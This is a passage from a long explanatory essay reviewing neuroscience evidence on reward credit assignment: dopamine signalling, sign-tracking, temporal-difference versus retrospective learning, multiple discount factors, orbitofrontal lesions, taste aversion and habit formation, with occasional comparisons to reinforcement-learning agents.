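The researchers then gave the rats a lever that turned on the cue without any stimulation. The VTA rats readily pressed it and the substantia nigra rats did not. Pressing the lever is better evidence that the rats valued the cue than approaching it is, because the VTA rats used a new action to get the cue. Yet when the rats could stimulate their own dopamine neurons by poking their noses into a hole, both groups did so about equally often.

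Saunders and colleagues narrowed the effect down further by exciting only the neurons that supply one part of the striatum:

| Destination of the dopamine | What the paired cue did | Did rats work for the cue? | Did rats work for the stimulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core of the nucleus accumbens | Attracted them | Yes | Yes |
| Medial shell of the nucleus accumbens | Nothing measurable | No | Yes |
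| Dorsal (upper) striatum | Made them circle | No | Yes |

The same cue therefore had very different effects depending on where the dopamine went, even though the rats worked about equally hard for the stimulation. Gradient routing similarly controls which of a language model's weights an outcome can change. The comparison is imperfect because the stimulation was both the reward and the teaching signal, and equal nose-poking is only a rough measure of equal reward.

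The learned response also disappeared quickly. In a related experiment, rats trained for 12 sessions and then saw the cue 25 times without stimulation. By the end, they responded to it about as little as they had in their first session.

### Same lever, same food

Animals given the same natural reward can also come to value different things. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) showed rats a lit lever for eight seconds, then withdrew it and dropped a banana-flavoured pellet into a tray. The rats got the pellet whatever they did. Some, called sign-trackers, learned to rush to the lever and touch it, while others, called goal-trackers, went to the tray and waited.

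Both kinds of rat learned their response at the same rate, so the lever was an equally good predictor for both. But the lever itself was more rewarding to the sign-trackers, which poked their noses into a hole more often than the other rats did to make it appear for two seconds without food.

Over six sessions, sign-trackers released more and more dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens when the lever appeared and less when the food came. Goal-trackers showed no such shift. Flagel and colleagues then gave rats flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, before each of seven training sessions. While active, the drug suppressed approaches to both the lever and the food tray. In an eighth session without the drug, the goal-trackers went to the tray as much as untreated rats did, so they had learned despite the drug. The sign-trackers still did not approach the lever.

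Differences in credit assignment seem to explain why rats given the same food learned different values, but the rats in the drug experiment came from two lines that researchers had bred for about 20 generations according to how actively they explored a new place. The sign-tracking line was more impulsive and more sensitive to drugs that mimic dopamine. It also released more dopamine in response to food before training began, so the same pellet may have been a bigger reward for those rats.

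Six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers among ordinary rats from a commercial breeder released similar amounts of dopamine for food at the start, then developed the same two patterns as the bred lines. The split therefore does not require different initial responses to food. However, these recordings do not show that dopamine caused the split, and the rats may have differed in other ways.

The claim that goal-tracking needs no dopamine also seems too strong. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* used a lever to produce sign-tracking and a click to produce goal-tracking. Blocking D1 receptors, one of the two main types of dopamine receptor, impaired learning of both behaviors, while blocking D2 receptors impaired learning only of sign-tracking.

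The rats might share a credit rule but differ in how they use what they learn. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* reproduces both behaviours by giving every simulated rat the same two learning systems and varying the balance between them. On this account, sign-tracking is still an example of equal reward leading to different acquired values, but it doesn't show that changing the credit rule would turn one kind of rat into the other.

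Devaluing the food can test whether the lever's value depends on it. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that sign-trackers keep approaching the lever after the food loses its value, but a later study disputed this, according to *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*. If the result holds, the lever resembles a proxy goal, because sign-trackers will work to get it and pursue it even when they no longer want the food.

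Dopamine also affects how strongly the lever attracts a rat at a given moment. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* describes an experiment in which researchers injected flupenthixol into the nucleus accumbens core of rats that had already been trained. The rats approached the lever less, and higher doses had larger effects, but goal-tracking hardly changed. So when an experimenter changes dopamine and tests the animal immediately, a change in behavior could reflect either what the animal has learned or its current motivation. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* describes this ambiguity as a long-standing problem. Flagel and colleagues' evidence about learning is much stronger because they tested the rats without the drug in the eighth session.

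### Dopamine as a prediction error

According to the leading theory, dopamine neurons broadcast δ, the temporal-difference error that trains a critic. Suppose a tone always comes before a drop of juice. At first the juice is a surprise, so the neurons respond to it. After training, the tone is the surprise and the juice is expected, so the response moves to the tone. If the juice doesn't come, the neurons fire less than usual. The neurons that Saunders and colleagues stimulated with a laser also came to respond to the cue, and their activity dipped when the expected laser did not come.

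The theory also explains blocking in animals, which resembles the blocking in Brown and Young's maze agents. An animal that already knows that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) stimulated VTA dopamine neurons in the stage when both cues appeared together, and the animals did learn about the added cue (reviewed in *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors*).

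This experiment comes close to changing only the credit, as with the lever agent. The food was the same with and without dopamine stimulation, but the added cue gained influence only with stimulation. However, animals will work for dopamine stimulation alone, so the stimulation may have acted as extra reward.

Taking dopamine away avoids that problem. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue after the reward instead of before it. Such a cue can remind an animal of that particular reward and signal that no more of it is coming. When they inhibited VTA dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue, the animals learned neither association. The researchers conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal that helps animals learn how events are related, not just how good they are. On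 that view, a burst of dopamine after a cue need not make the animal value the cue.

The dopamine response to a familiar cue depends on more than stored credit. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, after animals had unlimited food for 30 minutes, a food cue immediately triggered less dopamine release. A basic temporal-difference learner would lower its estimate of the cue's value only after experiencing the cue together with the less attractive food. The animals must have combined the learned association with their current lack of hunger.

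### Learning backwards from rewards

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose a different theory in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They argue that after an important event, such as a reward, the brain looks back at what came before it, and that dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

Looking back can give a different answer from looking ahead. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and sugar follows every time, but the animal also gets 300 drops of sugar without a tone. The probability of sugar after a tone is still 1. However, only 100 of the 400 drops had a tone before them, so the probability that a tone came before a given drop is 0.25. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

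P(sugar after tone) = P(tone before sugar) × number of drops / number of tones = 0.25 × 400 / 100 = 1.

In Jeong and colleagues' algorithm, called ANCCR, the animal learns how much more often a cue precedes a reward than it would by chance, then uses Bayes' rule to make predictions. Since the algorithm also reproduces blocking and many other classic results, the researchers designed 11 tests for which the two theories predict different results. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core of mice.

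In the simplest test, inexperienced mice received drops of sugar at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the sugar grew over time in every mouse, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. The prediction-error theory predicts that the response should be largest at first, when the sugar is most surprising, and then fall slightly. The response was also larger after a longer wait, whereas the theory predicts a larger response when a reward comes sooner than expected.

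In another test, a tone came three seconds before sugar, and then the researchers permanently extended the delay to nine seconds. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the tone's value should have fallen from 0.73 to 0.39. The mice soon changed the timing of their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. When the sugar stopped, the dopamine response to the tone outlasted the licking. This response fell faster when sugar still followed every tone but also came at other times, as in the example with 300 extra drops.

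The extinction result suggests that something about the tone's past importance persisted after the mice stopped acting on it. In Saunders and colleagues' rats, by contrast, the dopamine neurons stopped responding to the cue within one session without stimulation. The two experiments differed in species, reward and what the researchers measured, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

Jeong and colleagues also tested how earlier cues get credit for a reward. They trained mice on two cues in sequence, followed by sugar, and inhibited dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar came. A temporal-difference learner needs prediction errors at the second cue to learn about the first, so it learned nothing useful in their simulations. But all the mice learned the task, and the first cue came to trigger dopamine release. Jeong and colleagues also did not see the dopamine response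 move gradually from the reward back to the cue during training, although Amo and colleagues had reported such a shift the same year.

These results are hard to reconcile with the usual version of temporal-difference learning, but they do not rule out every version. The theory's predictions depend on how the animal divides its experience into states, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that someone could always propose states that fit the data. They also accept prediction errors in a broader sense, since their own algorithm uses errors about how often events occur.

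### Replies to the challenge

Qian and colleagues defended the standard theory with an experiment that added rewards to a task in which a cue predicted reward. Extra rewards without a cue weakened the original association more than those with their own cue. If the brain only looked back from rewards, they argued, both should weaken it, because neither follows the original cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as similar, so a reward after the new cue would partly support the old association as well. This explanation is reasonable but needs its own test, such as one with cues that the animals find very different.

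*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* provides circuit-level evidence for the standard theory. Dopamine in the lateral nucleus accumbens strengthened the response of certain striatal neurons to whatever the animal had just sensed. When the researchers activated those neurons, the dopamine neurons they influence responded roughly according to γV(now) − V(a moment ago), which is the temporal-difference error without the reward. The discount factor γ comes from the wiring, because striatal activity first raises and then lowers dopamine firing, and γ depends on the size of the rise relative to the dip. This circuit may still not explain everything an animal learns.

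The time between rewards is also a problem for standard models. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* found that the amount animals learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times less often, animals learn about ten times as much from each one, so learning takes the same total time. This held across a 20-fold range in the number of experiences. In a standard temporal-difference model with a fixed learning rate, more rewards would mean faster learning. The study also found that this proportional rule follows if animals learn by looking back after each reward.

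*Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time* (Cone, Clopath and Shouval, 2024) offers a third account. Its model keeps a signal that resembles a prediction error, but the network learns how to represent time instead of starting with a ready-made sequence of moments after each cue. Which cues acquire value could then depend on what the animal has learned about timing, even if the reward and the rest of the credit rule stay the same.

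For now, the prediction-error theory explains many experiments well, but researchers can't safely treat dopamine as a direct readout of δ. The dispute also affects what a credit experiment should vary, because if Jeong and colleagues are right, adding uncued rewards or changing the time between rewards could affect a cue's acquired value more than changing the discount factor.

### Many discount factors at once

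Most artificial agents have one discount factor, but the brain seems to have many. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine neurons in mice while odours predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Across 50 neurons from eight mice, the response to the odour generally fell as the delay grew, but much more steeply in some neurons than in others. The neurons' discount factors in one task correlated with those in another, which suggests that the discount factor is a property of the cell.

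This seems to conflict with Jeong and colleagues' finding that the dopamine response to a tone did not change when the delay grew from three to nine seconds. But Masset and colleagues' mice had learned several delays, each with its own odour, while Jeong and colleagues' mice had one tone and one change of delay. Masset and colleagues also recorded the firing of individual neurons, whereas Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release.

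Having several discount factors can separate the size of a reward from its timing. Suppose one neuron discounts by 0.9 per second and another by 0.6. A reward of 1 after two seconds is worth 0.81 to the first neuron and 0.36 to the second. A reward of 2 after about 8.6 seconds is also worth 0.81 to the first neuron, but only about 0.02 to the second. An animal with just the first neuron couldn't tell these rewards apart. With both, it can calculate the delay t from

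V₁/V₂ = (γ₁/γ₂)ᵗ.

For the nearer reward, 0.81/0.36 = 2.25 = 1.5², so t is two seconds. The reward's size cancels out of the ratio, so the calculation can work even before the estimates have finished growing, as long as both have grown at the same rate. With many discount factors, the same method can recover a whole schedule of future rewards. Masset and colleagues decoded expected reward times from the neurons' responses to the odours more accurately than a model with a single discount factor could.

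A spread of discount factors might also explain why people and animals often discount hyperbolically, with value falling quickly at first and then more slowly. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, showed that many exponential discounters can produce this pattern together. If their discount factors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, for example, their average valuation of a reward of 1 after t seconds is

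∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t).

An animal that used this average would prefer a reward of 1 now to a reward of 2 in three seconds, since 1 is more than 2/4. If both rewards were ten seconds further away, it would prefer the larger one, because 2/14 is more than 1/11. An animal with a single exponential discount rate would keep the same preference however much delay was added to both rewards. But an animal need not use a simple average. In simulations by Masset and colleagues, a network that received values at three discount factors could learn to apply whatever discounting a task required, and could switch between near and distant rewards.

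*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), a second *Nature* paper from the same month, reached a similar conclusion with 43 identified neurons from six animals. It uses a model from Sousa's doctoral thesis (2024), in which a population of neurons learns the probability of each combination of reward size and delay, not just an average value. According to a summary by the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), the institute behind the work, the neurons' combined activity predicted how the animals behaved while waiting for the reward. Their tuning also adapted when rewards usually came late. This is compatible with the stable differences Masset and colleagues found if the neurons shift together and keep their order from short-sighted to far-sighted.

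Discounting also varies by region. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that dopamine signals in rats discounted future rewards least in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and most in the outer part of the dorsal striatum. In Saunders and colleagues' rats, dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens made cues desirable, while dopamine in the dorsal striatum made cues trigger movement. Credit for distant rewards may therefore be more likely to make a cue desirable than to make it trigger a particular movement, although nobody has tested this directly.

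These recordings show what dopamine neurons signal about a reward the animal already expects, but not whether the neurons' discount factors shape its later choices. Masset told Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology that the next step is to understand how the brain uses this machinery in real decisions. One way would be to inhibit mainly the neurons that discount delayed rewards least during training, then let them work normally while the animal chooses between a small reward soon and a large one later. If the animal still chose the small reward more often than untreated animals did, the change would be in what it had learned, not just in how dopamine affected it at the moment of choice.

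## Evidence from brain lesions, taste aversion and habits

A burst of dopamine reaches many synapses at once, so an animal needs some other way to link a reward to the choice that earned it. Monkeys with damage to the front of the brain seem to lose much of this ability, although they still learn from reward.

### Credit for the wrong picture

Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010), in *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*, tested six macaques on a touchscreen game with three pictures. Each picture had its own chance of earning a reward, which drifted over a session of 300 choices. Halfway through, a different picture became the most likely to earn a reward. The pictures were new in every session and changed places at random, so the monkeys had to learn about the pictures rather than their positions. After a first round of testing, the researchers removed part of the orbitofrontal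 cortex, which lies just above the eyes, from three of the monkeys.

After surgery, these monkeys still found the best picture at the start of a session, but they failed to settle on the new best picture after the switch. They changed their choice 1.6 to 4.7 times as often as before surgery, which is evidence against some earlier theories that such failures come from an inability to give up an old choice.

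Suppose a monkey chooses picture A four times without reward, then chooses picture B and gets one. If it gives all the credit to B, it will be more likely to choose B next. If it instead credits all its recent choices, each one might count 0.7 times as much as the one after it, as with an eligibility trace when γλ is 0.7. B then gets a credit of 1, while the four choices of A get a total of 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24 = 1.77, so the reward for B strengthens the monkey's preference for A more than for B. If the monkey had chosen A only once, B would have received more credit than A, 1 compared with 0.7.

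The monkeys with lesions behaved much like this. After a long run of A, they were less likely to choose B again if it had just earned a reward than if it hadn't. Credit also spread forwards. If A had recently earned a reward, they were more likely to stay with B, even though that reward came before they chose B. An eligibility trace marks only past activity, so it cannot explain this forward spread. Recent rewards must also have strengthened whatever the monkeys did next.

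A reward for B made both groups less likely to choose C, which they had not chosen recently, so these monkeys were not choosing at random.

Walton and colleagues measured misplaced credit across thousands of choices with a regression that estimated how much each pairing of one of the last five choices with one of the last five outcomes influenced the monkey's next choice. Five of these 25 pairings match a choice with its own outcome, and the other 20 match it with the outcome of an earlier or later choice. Surgery greatly weakened the influence of the correct pairings and had no detectable effect on the incorrect ones. Healthy monkeys also misplaced credit, but correct credit normally had more influence. The brain therefore seems to assign credit in at least two ways at once, and the surgery mainly damaged the more precise one.

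Misplaced credit does little harm while a monkey keeps choosing the same picture, because most of the credit goes to that picture anyway. It should do more harm when the monkey mixes its choices, even if the best picture never changes. Walton and colleagues confirmed this with three schedules in which the chances of reward stayed fixed. The monkeys with lesions were slow to find the best picture only in the schedule with the lowest chances, which were half those in the schedule with the highest, and they caught up in the second half of the session.

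Both groups faced the same reward schedules, which suggests that credit assignment caused the difference in what they came to prefer. But only three monkeys had lesions, and their preferences were short-lived ones for pictures they saw in a single session. Nobody tested whether these preferences would carry over to new situations.

### Damage beyond the target

Walton and colleagues removed the tissue by suction, which can also cut nerve fibres that pass through it to other areas. Peter Rudebeck and colleagues compared suction with injections of a toxin that kills neurons but spares these fibres (summarised in Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues, 2024, *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*). Both methods made monkeys worse at adjusting their choices when a food lost its value, but only suction impaired their learning when the rewarded object changed.

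Eldridge and colleagues then looked for the cut fibres. In three macaques, they removed the orbitofrontal cortex from one side of the brain by suction and compared the two sides. They found fewer signs of fibres that carry the transmitter acetylcholine on the damaged side, in the front of the anterior cingulate cortex, which is also involved in adapting to such changes. They did not test the monkeys' behaviour, so the loss of these fibres is only a possible cause of the learning problem.

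Neuroscience News' *Two Distinct Brain Regions Have Independent Influence on Decision-Making* (2017) describes a later experiment by Rudebeck's team that used fibre-sparing lesions. Monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions tracked changing chances of reward as well as healthy monkeys did, but monkeys with lesions in the neighbouring ventrolateral prefrontal cortex could not.

The team also taught the monkeys which objects hid peanuts and which hid M&Ms, then let them eat their fill of M&Ms. Healthy monkeys and those with ventrolateral lesions now favoured the peanut objects, while those with orbitofrontal lesions still favoured the M&M objects. An animal can therefore lose the ability to learn how likely a choice is to bring a reward but still take account of what the reward is worth, and vice versa. Changing how an animal assigns credit need not change how it responds to devaluation.

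The ventrolateral lesions affected more than credit assignment, however, so a monkey with this damage might choose badly for several reasons. The lesions impaired learning from both correct and misplaced credit, whereas Walton and colleagues' monkeys still learned from misplaced credit. *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task* (Baxter, Gaffan and colleagues, 2009) also found that ventrolateral lesions made monkeys worse at using a strategy to collect rewards efficiently.

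The review *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* links credit assignment more specifically to area 47/12o, on the border between the orbitofrontal and ventrolateral regions. Walton and colleagues had mainly targeted areas 11 and 13, which are closer to the middle of the brain. If the review is right, their surgery may have impaired credit assignment by damaging nearby tissue or its connections.

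Folloni, Fouragnan and colleagues (2021), in *Ultrasound modulation of macaque prefrontal cortex selectively alters credit assignment–related activity*, disrupted area 47/12o in four monkeys without surgery by aiming ultrasound at it for 40 seconds. This can disturb neurons for half an hour or more with no sign of permanent damage. Afterwards, a reward did less to make a monkey repeat the choice that had earned it. The monkeys relied more on how much reward they had been getting overall, regardless of which choices had earned it. Ultrasound aimed at a different prefrontal area did not have this effect.

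Each monkey served as its own control, so this is better evidence about area 47/12o than a comparison between a few damaged and a few healthy animals. However, the ultrasound also weakened signals about the value of choices in the anterior cingulate cortex. This could be a consequence of poor credit assignment, but it shows that disrupting one small area can affect distant ones.

Damage to other brain areas can produce similar symptoms. *Critical role for the mediodorsal thalamus in permitting rapid reward-guided updating* reports that monkeys with fibre-sparing lesions in the thalamus could learn and track which object was best, but after they switched to another object, a reward did not make them stay with it. Stolyarova (2018), in *Solving the Credit Assignment Problem With the Prefrontal Cortex*, argues that several areas share information about options, choices and rewards, so experiments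 should target the connections between areas as well as the areas themselves.

Fibre-sparing lesions do not rule out a role for the orbitofrontal cortex in learning about causes. In *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning*, Jackson, Horst and colleagues (2016) taught marmosets two actions, then weakened the link between one action and its reward by also giving that reward without the action. Healthy animals respond by performing the action less. According to Stolyarova, damage to either the orbitofrontal or the anterior cingulate cortex prevented this adjustment.

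### People who know the rule

People misplace credit even when they know which choice earned a reward. In *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution*, Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues (2016) showed volunteers shapes that crossed a screen one at a time. Choosing a shape cost a little, and any reward for it arrived three seconds later, often after the volunteer had chosen another shape. The volunteers had practised with this delay. Free rewards in a different colour also appeared at random, and the researchers told the volunteers to ignore them.

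The volunteers mostly credited the shape they had chosen three seconds before a reward. But they also became more likely to repeat choices made less than a second and a half before the reward, even though those choices could not have earned it. If they had recently chosen one shape often, that shape also got some of the credit when a different shape earned a reward, as happened with the monkeys. Even the free rewards made them choose more shapes overall.

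Brain scans showed that people with stronger activity in the lateral (outer) orbitofrontal cortex after earned rewards misplaced less credit. This is only a correlation, but Stolyarova describes a study of patients that is consistent with it. In a game with three options, patients with lateral orbitofrontal damage had trouble learning, but those with damage to two other frontal areas did not.

In a second experiment, Jocham and colleagues came close to changing credit assignment alone. Volunteers repeatedly chose between two patterns, and each reward came after a random delay of up to a few choices. The true rule was always the same, but the instructions varied between blocks. The researchers told volunteers that each reward was for their current choice, for the choice one or two turns earlier, or for a recent choice that nobody could identify.

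Suppose a volunteer chooses pattern B, then pattern A, and then sees a reward. Volunteers who thought the reward was for their current choice tended to choose A again, while those who thought it was for their previous choice tended to choose B. When volunteers could not tell which choice had produced the reward, it strengthened all their recent choices. Their beliefs about what caused a reward therefore changed which pattern they came to prefer, even though the actual link between choices and rewards stayed the same. The experiment does not show that these preferences would outlast the instructions, and volunteers may have reasoned their way to a choice instead of learning by a different rule.

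### Tastes, lights and illness

Rats credit an outcome to some cues and not others. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats flavoured water from a tube that set off a light and a noise whenever they drank. The researchers then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or a poison, and gave others an electric shock. When they tested the cues separately, the rats that had become ill drank less of the flavoured water but not of plain water that came with the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse (Eelen, 2018, in *Classical Conditioning*).

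The original experiment lacked important controls, but later work supplied them, according to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Garcia (1981) recalls that after several journals rejected the paper, the team repeated the experiment with food pellets. Illness made rats avoid a pellet's taste but not its size, and shock made them avoid its size but not its taste.

If taste were simply the more noticeable cue, the rats should have avoided it after shocks as well. Brown and Young could describe their maze agents with one fixed table of how quickly each feature gains value, in which shape usually beat colour. For rats, the table would also have to depend on the outcome. The lever agent could imitate them if its update for each input j included a mask, as in gradient routing, that depended on the kind of outcome o:

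Δwⱼ = α × m(j, o) × A × (1 − p) × xⱼ.

In an idealised version, the mask would have these values:

| Cue | Illness | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | 1 | 0 |
| Light and noise | 0 | 1 |

An agent with this mask would never learn to avoid a light because of illness, however often illness followed the light. Real rats may be able to learn this to some degree, but within each of Garcia and Koelling's groups, the flavour and the light came before the same bad outcome, and the rats learned to avoid only one of them.

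Adult rats have eaten many meals, so they could have learned that stomach trouble comes from food. In 1982 Gemberling and Domjan found a similar split in one-day-old rats. Illness made them avoid a taste, and shock made them avoid a texture. This makes it much more likely that rats inherit the bias, and that inheritance therefore limits what they can learn to dislike after a particular kind of harm.

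### Learning across nine hours

Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when illness comes much later. Green and Rachlin, in *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, gave rats a saccharin solution and later spun them on a turntable. The rats learned to avoid saccharin even when the spinning came as much as nine hours after the drink. Eelen mentions experiments with delays of 24 hours.

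The window for dopamine at the striatal synapses that Yagishita and colleagues studied closes within a few seconds. A much slower trace could bridge nine hours, but it would also give credit to many things besides the taste. If the trace had a time constant of nine hours, the taste would still have 37% of its original credit when the rat became ill. So would every sound, sight and place the rat encountered at the same time, and later ones would have even more. A window this long is useful only if very few of the events within it can receive credit.

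Selective credit can still go to the wrong cause. Eelen retells a story from the psychologist Martin Seligman, who became ill the night after eating steak with béarnaise sauce. Seligman came to loathe the sauce, but not the steak, the restaurant or the other guests. Learning that the illness was flu did not make the sauce taste any better. If reward signals are evidence about value, as de Font-Reaulx proposes, people should be able to discount a signal once they know that it misled them. The anecdote suggests that some learned dislikes persist despite new information about their cause, though one case cannot refute the theory.

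Avoiding a taste is also different from disliking it. *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* reports experiments in which rats drank a flavored liquid and then received a high dose of lithium chloride (which causes nausea), a lower dose of it, or lactose in the gut. All three made the rats drink less of the liquid, but only the high dose made them respond to it with the mouth movements of disgust. The high dose also made rats less willing to work for the liquid, but lactose did not. So a rat that has learned to drink less of something may still value it as much as before by another measure.

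### Pressing for unwanted food

Long training can make an action persist after the animal has stopped wanting what it brings. In 1982 Adams, who had run the sucrose-pellet experiment with Dickinson, reported that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets.

One explanation is that two systems in the brain drive pressing. Suppose the first adds 1 to the urge to press while the rat wants the pellet, and 0 when it doesn't. The second adds a stored tendency that grows by 0.005 with each rewarded press and doesn't depend on whether the rat still wants the pellet. After 100 rewarded presses, devaluation reduces the total urge from 1.5 to 0.5, a drop of two thirds. After 500, it reduces the urge from 3.5 to 2.5, a drop of less than a third.

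In this model, reward strengthens pressing at the same rate throughout. The rat wants the pellet as much after 500 presses as after 100, so all the additional strength is habit. The lever agent is an extreme case because it can learn only habits. Evidence that reward made a behaviour stronger or more persistent is not enough to show that an agent has come to value something.

Researchers have had much more trouble producing habits in people than in rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) notes that long training produced habits in rats in many studies, but reports five failed attempts to produce them in people. An earlier study by Tricomi and colleagues seemed to succeed, but several teams could not replicate it.

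*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* had more success with a phone game, in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. However, people who engaged more with the game were more likely to keep adjusting their behaviour to the outcome's value, even though they got more training and more rewards. An exploratory analysis also linked learning directly from reward, without a model of consequences, to goal-directed behaviour rather than habit. Both results fit poorly with the simple idea that habits grow with every reward.

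Another way to detect a habit is to change the rules so that responding prevents the reward. A person acting out of habit should keep responding anyway. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed to detect habits with this method. People have habits outside the laboratory, so the training may have been too short, or a sudden change in an experiment may make people stop and think. Either way, researchers cannot assume that the amount of training that produces a habit in a rat will produce one in a person.

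Brain damage can also make behaviour look habitual without any extra training. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) discusses six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle of the frontal lobes, who had trouble adjusting their behaviour when their goal changed. Rudebeck's monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions similarly kept choosing the objects that hid M&Ms after eating their fill of the sweets. They may still have wanted M&Ms, or they may have failed to connect the objects with a food they no longer wanted. Offering them M&Ms directly would help distinguish these explanations. A monkey that refused the M&Ms but still picked the objects would have lost its appetite for the food without changing its choices to match.
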